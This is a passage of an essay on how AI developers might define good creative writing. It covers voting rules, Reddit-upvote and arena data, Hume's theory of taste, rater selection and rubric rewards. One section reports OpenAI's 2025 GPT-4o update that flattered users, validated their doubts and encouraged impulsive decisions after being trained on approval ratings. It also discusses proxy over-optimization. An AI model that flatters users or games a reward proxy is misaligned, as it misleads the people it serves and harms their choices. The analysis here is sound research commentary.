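Other proposals come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects to Borda with a smaller example, in which three people out of five put blue first and red still wins. It proposes a maximal lottery instead, which is a set of probabilities for producing each text, chosen so that no other set would beat it on average in a vote. If one text beats every other, as P does, the lottery always picks it. Sometimes no text does, as when a third of readers rank three stories in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the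 rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the lottery picks each story a third of the time.

Developers can approximate this with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any competing model, without first scoring each answer. Halpern and colleagues report that it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total satisfaction when each rater supplies one comparison. When raters choose very consistently, the worst-case loss from standard training is at least about twice that of Nash learning. But when a majority prefers P to every rival, Nash learning gives the other 45 readers nothing they like. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning a model with groups in proportion to their size. In the example, the simplest version would produce P 55% of the time and M 45%.

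A magazine with one back cover has to choose one poem, but a writing system that produces millions of texts can realistically aim for a mixture. These rules are different answers to the question of how to treat people who disagree, and none of them can show which of P and M is better.

### Upvotes as a measure of good writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the test of creative writing that scores quality by Reddit upvotes, shows how much work it takes to turn votes into training data. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a forum with 18.9 million subscribers where people post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. The researchers discarded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes. They kept a pair only if the two totals differed by at least 25% and the story with more upvotes was the newer one, so that it could not have won just by being posted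 earlier. In 65% of the resulting pairs the winner was the longer story, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

The filtering mattered more than the quantity of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction, reached 70% and was strongly biased toward longer stories. Both did worse than the same model trained on the much smaller filtered set. The best trained reward models picked the winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose model tested.

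So Reddit's preferences are fairly predictable, but it is less clear how widely people elsewhere share them. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 new prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. They then showed these pairs to 46 crowd workers in the US and UK, who preferred the reward model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. That is better than guessing, but the margin is small for stories ranked first and last out of 64.

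The researchers also read 50 of the Reddit pairs themselves and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. These may make a story better, or may just be popular on a forum. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged. Other researchers have run experiments comparing general readers with trained ones to see how much it matters who votes. An upvote also isn't really a comparison, since someone can upvote one story without having opened the other.

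### Votes in model arenas

In a model arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one. The arena uses these votes to give each model a Bradley-Terry score. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It estimates how an answer's style affected its chance of winning, after allowing for which model wrote it.

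Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length and other features of style. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, and greater length with 8%. These effects are small on any one vote, since 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50% against an otherwise equal answer. But they add up over many votes, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking when the researchers adjusted for style. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes in a smaller arena. Lists and bold text were more strongly associated with winning there than length was when analyzed together.

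Some of this may not be bias. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a similar adjustment in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* to separate how an answer is written from what it contains. That distinction is useful for a question about tax law, but removing the effect of varied vocabulary in a poem may remove part of what readers were right to like. Even for ordinary questions, longer answers may win because they are more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of models' abilities, and they recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. The votes alone can't determine which features of style should count, because that requires a view about what good writing is.

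Arena rankings can also be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from a smaller test with expert raters and carefully written prompts were more robust. The overall ranking may also reflect the preferences of few individual users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users and found that their average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. This figure probably exaggerates how much people differ, because one person's votes give a very noisy ranking of many models, and a different scoring formula showed much less divergence.

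### When voters can see the count

Arena users choose without knowing how others have voted. Reddit readers often do, because popular comments usually appear higher on the page. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested what difference this knowledge makes. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, used a website called Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted.

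Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Every world had the same songs and a random set of participants, so large differences between the worlds had to come from the influence of earlier choices on later ones. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random arrangement, and then with the most popular songs at the top for participants who could see the counts.

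In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. Hits were bigger and flops did worse. The worlds also differed more in which songs became hits than random halves of the independent group did. Both effects were stronger when the page put popular songs first. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and those that did worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

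Salganik and colleagues call a song's share of downloads in the independent group its "quality", but that share is also a count of votes. The experiment therefore shows that when people can see each other's votes, the totals no longer reliably measure what the same people would have chosen on their own. It doesn't show that crowds fail to recognize good music. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would find a clear winner and much agreement, and might reasonably conclude that the winning song was exceptional. In another world, with the same songs and the same kind of listeners, a different song could have won. In a later experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), researchers distorted the information about popularity. This weakened the relationship between songs' appeal and their popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

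The view that votes settle matters of taste works better if only independent votes count, and developers can collect those by hiding the counts from voters. If the actual totals settled it, which song is best would depend partly on who logged on first. LitBench's timing rule is only a partial substitute for hiding the counts. It ensures that the winning story overtook an older one, but early luck could still have helped it do so. Even with the counts hidden, votes would still reflect what listeners had already learned to like from the radio.

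### Approval as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval a more direct role in training, with bad results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, saw by April 27 that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

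OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also says that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favor agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. This looks like over-optimization, in which training raises the score on a proxy while what the proxy is meant to measure gets worse.

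Votes had also favored releasing the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, whose ratings and choices suggested they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they couldn't point to a failed test, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision wrong.

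A defender of votes can say that OpenAI counted the wrong ones. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who enjoys being told that their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after losing their savings, and might then vote against the update. This reply is fair, but anyone who makes it must accept that some votes deserve more weight than others because the voter knows more or has had longer to think. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about its testers, whose work it describes as involving "judgment and taste". It promised to give their impressions more weight, and to block a release based on such evidence even when users appear to like the new model.

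## The view that good judges settle it

By promising to give its testers' impressions more weight, even against users' ratings, OpenAI assumes that some people's taste is better than others'. Hume's essay is the best-known attempt to justify that assumption. Hume concludes that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, critics with five qualities that most people lack. On this view, a reader who ranks Ogilby equal to Milton is mistaken, no matter how many other readers agree, because good judges of poetry would rank them differently.

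### From feeling to a standard

Hume thinks a feeling cannot be false, but that something may be wrong with a reader who is bored by Milton. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a man with jaundice doesn't insist on his view of colours. We say a thing's true colour is the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, even if we think colour exists only in the mind. Likewise, the proper feeling about a poem is the one people have when they are in a good state to respond to it.

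This view works only if people in a good state respond in much the same way. Hume's evidence is that some works go on pleasing people who have little else in common. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later still pleased readers in Paris and London, despite changes in government, religion and language. Hume infers that human nature makes some qualities pleasing and others displeasing. Apart from some blameless differences of temperament and culture, he thinks people disagree because many of them miss those qualities or because something interferes with their response.

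Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to show that some people notice more than others. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza give their opinions of a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

### What the key proves

The key was in the barrel regardless of what anyone thought of the wine, so it is independent evidence that the two men tasted something the others missed. It doesn't show that their preferences are better or that a hint of leather makes wine worse, because a drinker who liked the taste could see the key and still like it. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that nothing in the story links the taste of leather and iron to a judgment of the wine's quality.

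The same gap appears with paintings. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, one disciple's receding hand is too large. Measuring the hand can confirm this, but it can't establish that the size is a fault. In a cubist painting, it might not be one.

Hume tries to show how a good critic can prove a bad one wrong, using general rules of art that critics draw from works that have pleased widely. The good critic states a rule, gets the bad one to admit that it holds in works he already likes, and then shows that it applies to the work he has misjudged. The bad critic has to conclude that he missed something. Hume compares producing such a rule to finding the key in a story from Don Quixote, in which two men are mocked for tasting iron and leather in a wine until a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom of the barrel.

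Christopher MacLachlan doubts this, in a paper that Babich (2019) reprinted in *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. Nobody laughs at the kinsmen in Cervantes' version. Hume added the mockery, which turns the story into one about a minority who were right. But he then uses rules to silence a critic who departs from established opinion, so the rules protect the majority, which the key had proved wrong in the story. Both kinsmen would have failed a test for good judges that rewards agreement with everyone else.

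### The five qualities

Hume calls the ability to notice small things *delicacy*. The test of a good palate is whether it can detect faint flavours in a mixture. In a story narrated by a seven-year-old, a reader with delicacy will notice the one word that no child would use, and will feel that the story weakens there.

*Practice* makes these responses clearer. Someone reading their first sonnet may be able to say only that they like it, but after reading hundreds they can say that the turn comes too late. Hume also wants critics to read each important work more than once, because the first reading is hurried and confused, and some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome.

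A critic learns how much praise to give through *comparison*. Someone who has read only one detective story may think its twist is brilliant, because people naturally assume that the best thing they know is the best there is. Hume says that even the coarsest painting has some lustre and the most vulgar ballad some harmony, and that only someone who knows better ones will find them poor.

*Freedom from prejudice* requires critics to ignore whether the author is a friend or a rival and to take up the point of view of the audience the work was made for. An adult who finds a picture book repetitive should consider how it sounds to a three-year-old at bedtime.

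Finally, *good sense* lets a critic keep a whole work in mind, see how its parts fit together and judge whether they serve its purpose. To judge the ending of a mystery, a reader has to remember the early chapters and work out whether the solution follows from them.

Windsor observes that two of Hume's five qualities of a good judge, practice and comparison, are procedures for improving taste, while the other three are characteristics of the critic. An employer recruiting judges can therefore provide practice and comparisons but has to look for people who already have good sense. Hume thinks very few people have all five qualities.

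### The circle and the regress

The view seems circular. If good stories are the ones good judges approve, and we recognize good judges by the stories they approve, we can't identify either. A developer who hired raters for liking good stories, and then used their ratings to find out which stories were good, would learn nothing.

Peter Kivy replied in 1967, in a paper also in Babich's collection, that we can recognize three of the qualities without looking at anyone's opinions about art. People show good sense and fairness in matters other than art, and Hume suggests elsewhere that people with strong emotional reactions to life tend to have delicate taste as well. Kivy concedes that practice and comparison remain circular, because we must know what is excellent to tell whether a critic has compared degrees of excellence.

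Windsor almost reverses this. Practice and comparison require only seeing many varied works, including bad ones, since a critic who had seen only masterpieces couldn't judge how bad a bad painting was. Delicacy is the difficult case. Hume recommends cultivating a taste for art as a remedy for excessive emotional sensitivity, which suggests that sensitive people don't already have that taste.

Windsor uses the test of time to avoid this circularity. Readers in many countries and centuries have gone on liking Homer, and that evidence doesn't depend on knowing who the true judges are. Critics can work out which qualities please in works like Homer's, then test whether a candidate notices the same qualities when they are faint. A candidate who passes has some authority to judge new work.

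The test may not be independent of critics, because a painter's reputation may need a critic to revive it. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and didn't recover until the twentieth, when the critic Roberto Longhi championed him. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts the praise, as long as it becomes widespread and lasts.

A more serious worry is that each generation knows what earlier ones admired, just as most of the listeners in Music Lab could see how often others had downloaded each song. Homer may therefore owe some of his fame to his earlier reputation. Hume partly anticipates this when he says that foreigners and later generations see through an undeserved reputation. Readers who have never heard of a poet's reputation judge independently of his earlier admirers, as listeners in one Music Lab world did of those in another, so their admiration is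 much better evidence. But most of Hume's examples, such as Homer, Virgil and Terence, come from a single tradition in which readers learned from earlier readers what to read.

Kivy thinks a regress remains even without the circle. Suppose Smith defends a poem by citing a critic who admires it, and Jones answers that the critic lacks good sense. "Good sense" is a term of praise as well as a description, so Smith and Jones are now disputing the value of the critic instead of the value of the poem. Hume answers that whether someone has good sense is a question of fact, and that everybody agrees good sense is worth having.

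Windsor thinks the first half of this answer succeeds, but doubts that the same qualities make someone a good judge of every art. Some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, and the critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them first. Windsor suggests there may be many "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own standard and kind of good critic. That would stop the regress at a fact about what the members of each world enjoy, but it would give outsiders no reason to care about that enjoyment.

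### Whether judges make a work good

Suppose every true judge admires a story. On the constitutive reading of Hume, their admiration is what makes the story good, so a properly qualified panel can't be wrong. On the detective reading, their admiration is only evidence that the story is good, so the panel can be wrong, though it is less likely to be wrong than anyone else.

Hume's text supports both readings. He calls the judges' joint verdict the standard itself, which sounds as if the verdict makes a work good. But he also says that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the barrel, and that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce our feelings about them. This suggests that the judges detect something that was already there.

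Caravaggio's reputation is a problem for the constitutive reading. If the critics of each period make paintings good or bad, his paintings got worse in the seventeenth century and better in the twentieth, even though the paintings themselves did not change. A defender can reply that the critics who dismissed him were not true judges, because prejudice disqualifies a critic and historians often blame his decline on personal attacks by a rival, Giovanni Baglione. But then the standard is what critics would have said without the prejudice, and their actual verdicts are only evidence of it.

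Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares Hume's critics to judges in some common-law traditions. Such a judge must follow earlier decisions, but each new decision becomes part of the law, so the judge both finds the law and makes it. Windsor objects that Galgut lets the critics largely determine the rules of art, when Hume needs those rules to identify the critics.

The detective reading fits the argument from Homer better. On this reading, beauty still depends on people, because the judges detect how human beings respond when nothing gets in the way. It also means a panel's ratings are a proxy, even if a very good one, so developers would have reason to ask the same judges again a year later, or to show the stories to a panel in another country. If a model learned to allow for the judges' habitual errors, it could in principle be more accurate than they were.

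### Why a contented reader should care

In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines a man called Oliver who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. He meets Oscar, an ideal critic, who urges him to perfect his taste. Oliver could accept that Oscar is a better judge and still ask what that has to do with him, since he already enjoys the things he likes. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson calls this the "real problem" with Hume's essay: why should people who are content with lesser works care what ideal judges enjoy?

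Levinson's answer starts from his view that a work's value is its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves, as Riggle (2013) explains in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*. Masterpieces that have stood the test of time evidently have this capacity to a high degree, and ideal critics are the people who can appreciate them fully. When such critics prefer some unfamiliar work, this is a sign that it offers similar rewards. So Oliver should care about their verdicts because, if he learns to see what they see, he can expect better experiences than the ones he has now.

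This gives Oliver a good reason to try Mozart, but it doesn't show that he will be better off with Oscar's taste. Hume says that a greatly inferior work gives pain to someone who knows the best of its kind. If Oliver spends most evenings listening to the radio with friends, an education that taught him to love Mozart but made the radio unbearable might leave him with less enjoyment overall. Hume grants that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner, but insists that delicate taste in art is always desirable because it gives us our finest pleasures. That doesn't show that the finer pleasures would make up for the ones Oliver would lose.

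Riggle's own objection is that Oliver is attached to Radiohead as more than a source of rewarding experiences. The music is part of his life, and he fears that changing his taste would damage that bond, much as moving away can damage a friendship. Finding more rewarding music wouldn't remove this worry, just as meeting more amusing people doesn't give anyone a reason to drop their friends.

The problem assumes that an object's aesthetic value is nothing more than its capacity to please. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinson reads Hume as holding this view, and James Shelley disputes it. If the value lies elsewhere, pleasure might be how a reader recognizes merit rather than what merit consists in. Oliver would then have a reason to listen to Oscar even if doing so brought him no more pleasure, because he may be overlooking something good or admiring something that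 doesn't deserve it. A person can want to correct a comfortable false belief for much the same reason.

Hume's text does not clearly favour either of them. He says that poetry aims to please, and that if the supposed faults of a poem please us, they cannot be faults. Both remarks support Levinson. But he also says that history aims to instruct and oratory to persuade, and that we should judge each work by how well it achieves its purpose. The encyclopedia also raises a doubt about reading beauty as a capacity. "This vase is brittle" can be true even if nobody drops it, whereas Hume denies that verdicts of taste are true or false.

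The dispute affects how developers could tell whether a model trained on expert taste had succeeded. If Levinson is right, people who spend time with the stories the model rates highly should eventually find them more rewarding than the ones they used to choose, and a long enough trial could check this. If merit is something other than the capacity to please, people in the trial might not find those stories more rewarding, even if the judges and the model were right about them.

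### Selecting raters

Developers who accept Hume's view need ratings from people who are as close to true judges as they can find. The Anthropic spokesperson's description of an "experienced practitioner" covers practice, and perhaps comparison, but not the other three qualities.

Screening for delicacy calls for a test with a known correct answer, like the key in the barrel. Developers could replace one sentence in a published story with another that is slightly wrong for the narrator, mark it and four others, and ask candidates which one doesn't belong. With ten such stories, a candidate who guessed would get six or more right only 0.6% of the time. Screening candidates by how often they agree with other raters is easier, but it would reject people like Sancho's kinsmen, who noticed what others missed. The test, like the key, shows only what candidates notice, so someone could find every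 substitute and still prefer half of them to the original sentences.

Raters could practice on stories of the relevant kind before their scores count. Developers could repeat some stories a week later, without telling the raters, to see whether their judgments had settled. The annotators for *Beyond Correctness* had eight hours of training, which is enough to learn a scoring scale but much less practice than Hume had in mind, so it makes sense to recruit people who have already read a great deal. Having raters read each story again before giving a final score would also help them recognize showy writing that soon becomes tiresome.

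Comparison requires examples ranging from very bad to excellent. A rater who sees only the output of language models may give full marks to the best of a mediocre batch. Mixing in unlabelled stories by good human writers would show raters how much better a story could be.

Blinding deals with one part of prejudice by keeping raters from knowing who or what wrote a story and how others scored it. But Hume also wants critics to adopt the intended audience's point of view, and hiding a text's origin can make that harder. A rater who doesn't know that a story is for nervous eight-year-olds may mark it down for being too gentle. So developers should hide the author's identity and others' scores, but tell raters who the story is for.

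Developers have no obvious way to test raters for good sense. A comprehension test can show whether raters remember the early chapters, and asking for written reasons may expose careless raters. But Hume's critic also has to judge whether the parts of a story serve the whole. To grade a test of that, developers would already need to know whether the ending suits the story, which is part of what they are hiring the raters to decide.

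The developers then have to combine the verdicts. If the two kinsmen were among ten wine tasters, a vote would discard both the leather and the iron, because nine of the ten would report no leather and nine would report no iron. Each kinsman missed what the other tasted, so the best description of the wine combines their reports. Hume says that many people with a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. Raters could therefore score a story alone, read one another's observations without seeing the scores, and then score it again. The second scores would be less independent, but keeping the first would let developers see how much the observations changed them.

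A cheaper option is to ask a language model to simulate a judge with the five qualities, but describing the qualities in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model has them. Developers would have to give the model the same tests, using freshly altered stories that can't have been in its training data. They should also check that its verdict stays the same when they swap the order of two stories, as Li and colleagues did with Gemini. The test of time is a poor check here, because a model that ranks Milton above Ogilby may only be repeating three centuries of criticism it was trained on.

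## The view that the standards of a craft settle it

On this view, a poem is good if it meets the standards of its craft, much as a sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language. English speakers made the rules of English together, but any one speaker can still get them wrong. Similarly, a reader can be wrong about a sonnet, and so can a panel of critics who misunderstand what sonnets are meant to do. Critics deserve attention because they know the standards, not because their approval makes a poem good. Developers who accept this view should train models to meet the standards, and treat ratings as evidence of whether a text meets them.

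Philosophers disagree about where to find the standards of a craft. Some look to general rules, some to works that have lasted, and some to the norms of particular practices, such as writing haiku.

### Rules of art

Hume begins by looking for "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled", but ends by calling the joint verdict of true judges the standard of taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Costelloe argues that the general rules of art are Hume's real standard. That would help developers, who could apply a rule to a new poem without finding a true judge.

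Hume thinks critics draw these rules from works that have pleased widely, and that nobody can work them out by reasoning alone. The Italian poet Ariosto broke several of them by telling wildly improbable stories, mixing comedy with seriousness and repeatedly interrupting himself. Hume says Ariosto pleases in spite of these faults, because he writes clearly and forcefully and invents so much. But if readers turned out to enjoy the interruptions, Hume would drop the rule against them. The rules therefore summarize what pleases people, and it is hard to see how a summary could make a poem good.

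Hume also gives very few examples of rules, and according to the encyclopedia, the essay contains no clear one. Windsor finds one elsewhere in Hume's work, that painters should balance their figures on their centre of gravity, because an unbalanced figure suggests falling and pain. Someone painting the fall of the rebel angels would have to break this rule. Windsor thinks we can use the rules to judge a work only piece by piece, and that this is why Hume didn't make them his standard. Knowing that Caravaggio painted one hand too large tells us little about how good the whole painting is.

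The philosopher Mary Mothersill raises a more general problem in her encyclopedia essay *Hume, David*. She argues that we can safely say a poem with force and clearness of expression has some claim to beauty, but only because "force" and "clearness" are already words of praise. A more definite rule isn't binding, because a poem can break it and still please. Hume himself notices that everyone applauds elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, but when critics turn to particular works, they discover that they meant different things by these words.

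### Works that have lasted

If critics draw the rules from admired works, perhaps the works themselves are the standard. Mothersill suggests that Hume may have thought of a standard as a clear instance, like the standard metre bar, rather than as a rule. Someone judging a new epic would then compare it with the *Iliad*.

In *Beauty Restored* (1984), Mothersill defends two claims that seem to conflict: that some judgments of taste are true, and that there are no laws of taste. If a poem is beautiful because of its clarity, it seems that any other poem with the same clarity should be beautiful too, other things being equal. Her essay on Hume suggests a way out. Homer's clearness of expression may be peculiar to the *Iliad*, so a reader can admire it there without having to admire the *Aeneid*, even if critics use the same phrase for both. Zangwill (2023), in *Notes to Aesthetic Judgment*, finds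 it hard to be gripped by the puzzle. A reviewer for Hyperallergic's *Reader's Diary* objects that Mothersill restricts such judgments to single things, when people also say that roses are beautiful. But people can't use that generalization to judge whether a particular rose is a good one.

On this version of the view, the test of time picks out the works that serve as standards. Anthony Savile, who wrote a book about the test, thinks a work must not only survive but also keep holding people's attention when they understand it properly. Over a century or two, advertising and the author's friendships stop mattering.

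The obvious drawback is how long this takes. Windsor mentions Thomas Kinkade, whose paintings are very popular although critics dislike them, and imagines checking in two centuries whether anyone remembers him. A developer needs to know sooner than that whether a new poem is any good. Windsor also points out that a set of masterpieces does not by itself provide a way to measure other works. A reader comparing a new epic with the *Iliad* has to see which similarities matter, and if Mothersill is right, there is no formula for doing so.

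### The norms of each practice

In *Being for Beauty* (2018), Dominic McIver Lopes looks for the standards in social practices, each with its own norms. A good haiku often sets two images side by side and leaves the reader to connect them, while a good sonnet often develops a thought and then turns it around. A critic who complains that a haiku has no argument is applying the wrong norms. Hume noticed something similar in music. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that you will never convince a man with no ear for Italian music that a Scottish tune isn't better.

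This is the most plausible form of the view. It explains why a feature can be a merit in one kind of poem and a fault in another, which general rules of art cannot easily explain. It also gives a learner something to get right, since anyone can find out what haiku poets count as a good haiku by reading haiku and talking to the poets. It doesn't provide a way to rank haiku against sonnets, though few people want to do that.

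This view has difficulty with poems that break the norms of their craft. Early free verse failed by the norms of the metrical poetry its readers knew. A defender can say that the free-verse poets were founding a new practice, but anyone who writes an incompetent sonnet could say the same. We could require that other poets take up the new practice and that readers go on enjoying it. But then other people's responses over time, not the norms of an existing craft, decide whether the first free-verse poems were good.

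### Why no list of features is enough

Even when everyone agrees on the standards, someone has to tell whether a particular poem meets them. Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, argued that no neutral description of a work can settle this. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can tell that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. The vase is delicate because of its colour and shape, yet someone who hasn't seen it can accept a neutral description, however complete, and still wonder whether it is delicate.

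Sibley contrasts "delicate" with "intelligent". Neither word has a fixed definition, but being good at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. Aesthetic words don't work like this, because the features typical of delicate things, such as pale colours and gentle curves, are also typical of insipid ones. A regular metre can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous, and a colour that makes one picture delicate might spoil another.

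Sibley then imagines someone who has no taste and wants to hide that fact. This person observes carefully, works out rules for when other people call things delicate, and often says the right thing. But a slight change in an object can make the rules fail without warning. Sibley says such a person has guessed that the object is delicate, not seen that it is.

Sibley allows a few exceptions to his argument, such as a description of a face so grotesque that it must be hideous. He also grants that neutral features can rule a word out. For example, a painting made up only of pale blue and grey bars on a fawn ground cannot be garish. A defender of rules can therefore reply that rules are still useful for rejecting work, even if they can't establish that a work is good. That is true, but a poem can avoid every known fault and still be dull. Sibley's argument also covers only words like "delicate"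 and "moving", not whether a work is good overall, although he says he would deny that rules settle that too.

### Scoring by rubric

Developers increasingly train models with rubrics, written lists of criteria for scoring an output. The method began to spread in 2025 as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that criteria draw on expert guidance, cover many aspects of quality, be weighted by importance, and include "pitfalls", or common errors that lose points. It also recommends that a scorer be able to assess each item in isolation, without specialist knowledge. Judging items in isolation works well for a medical answer that must mention a drug's side effects, but for a poem it excludes much of what Hume wanted from good sense, the ability to see how the parts fit together.

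A language model usually writes the criteria. The prompt in *OpenRubrics* (2025) tells the model to compare better and worse answers to a request, note what the better ones did, and turn those observations into universal principles. Under this prompt, any criterion that mentions a particular name, fact or topic is invalid. This resembles how Hume thinks critics discover the rules of art, except that the model generalizes from a few answers instead of centuries of reading. In *MetaRubric* (2026), by contrast, the model starts from a reference answer and may not use the candidates' answers to decide what to require. It also labels each criterion by severity, from "nice to have" to "must have", with a separate label for things an answer should not do. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes advice to keep criteria from overlapping, so that an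 answer doesn't lose points twice for one mistake.

A second model then does the scoring. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which applies the method to open-ended writing, it gives each criterion a whole-number score up to a stated maximum. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the maxima:

reward = (s_1 + s_2 + ... ) / (m_1 + m_2 + ... )

Suppose the request is for a short elegy. A developer who wants to discourage vague sentiment might write the first two columns of this table:

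| Criterion | Maximum | Hat poem | Wotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than four lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names something that belonged to the dead person | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Includes a smell, sound, taste or texture | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Includes a comparison | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns to the object in the last line | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't name an emotion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 2 |

These are sensible criteria, and a teacher might give a class much the same advice. The following poem gets full marks:

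> Grandad's hat is on the shelf.
> It smells of cheese, like cheese itself.
> He wore it when he went to Spain.
> He will not wear that hat again.

The last column gives scores for Henry Wotton's seventeenth-century epitaph for the wife of Sir Albertus Morton. In two lines, Wotton writes that her husband died first, and that she "for a little tried / To live without him, liked it not, and died." The epitaph receives a reward of 0.2, which is lower than the 0.4 a text receives in *Writer-R1* when the scoring model fails to return a valid score.

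Training magnifies the mistake. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, a model writes several answers to a prompt. Developers then adjust each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the group were these two poems, the hat poem would get +1 and the epitaph −1, and training would make poems like the hat poem more likely.

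The developer could try to improve the rubric, but a rule against cheese would eventually penalize a good poem, such as an elegy for a cheesemonger in which the smell might be the best detail. Adding a three-point criterion, "the poem is moving", gets closer to what the developer wants, but the hat poem still wins by 10 to 5 even if the scorer gives Wotton all three points and the hat poem none. Wotton wins only if that criterion is worth more than eight points, nearly as much as all the others together. The ranking then depends on whether the scorer can tell that a poem is moving, which is the judgment the rubric was supposed to replace.

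Rubrics that experts write for people also require taste to apply. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a rubric for fiction, reviewed by distinguished professors of creative writing, with nine elements, including characterization, dialogue, and mood and atmosphere. It lists what to look at, but the reader still needs taste to decide whether the dialogue is any good. The same paper describes the Consensual Assessment Technique, a way of judging poems and stories without set criteria.

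### Criteria without a sum

Some developers keep the criteria but don't add up points. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model (2025) partly on the model's own comparisons of pairs of its answers. The model judged the answers against core criteria such as clarity, rules against known tricks such as opening with praise for the user, and staff-written criteria for particular tasks. The rule against opening praise is compatible with Sibley's argument, because it treats such praise as a fault without implying that an answer without it is good.

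Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, apply a similar idea to creative writing. Their reward model writes criteria for the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then picks which of two texts is better as a whole. They argue that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed point of comparison. Judging the texts as wholes avoids the trouble with the hat poem, since the model can take all six criteria into account and still pick Wotton. Sibley says critics often support a verdict in this way, by pointing out features until other people see what they have seen.

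But if the criteria no longer determine the winner, something else must, and for stories in Wei and colleagues' reward model, that is mainly upvotes. They trained the model to pick winners using LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories and 6,000 examples of greetings and blessings. It may describe a story in terms of suspense and atmosphere, but it learned which story should win mostly from how Reddit users voted.

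Wei and colleagues' system also has one strict rule about craft. A text gets +2 if it wins its comparison and −2 if it loses, then loses 5 points if it is long and was written without an outline, or short and was written with one. So a short poem that wins but was outlined scores −3, less than the −2 for one that loses but wasn't. Wei and colleagues think that planning stifles short pieces. That may be good advice for a language model, but plenty of poets plan their sonnets, and readers don't usually mark a sonnet down for it.

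### Training on admired works

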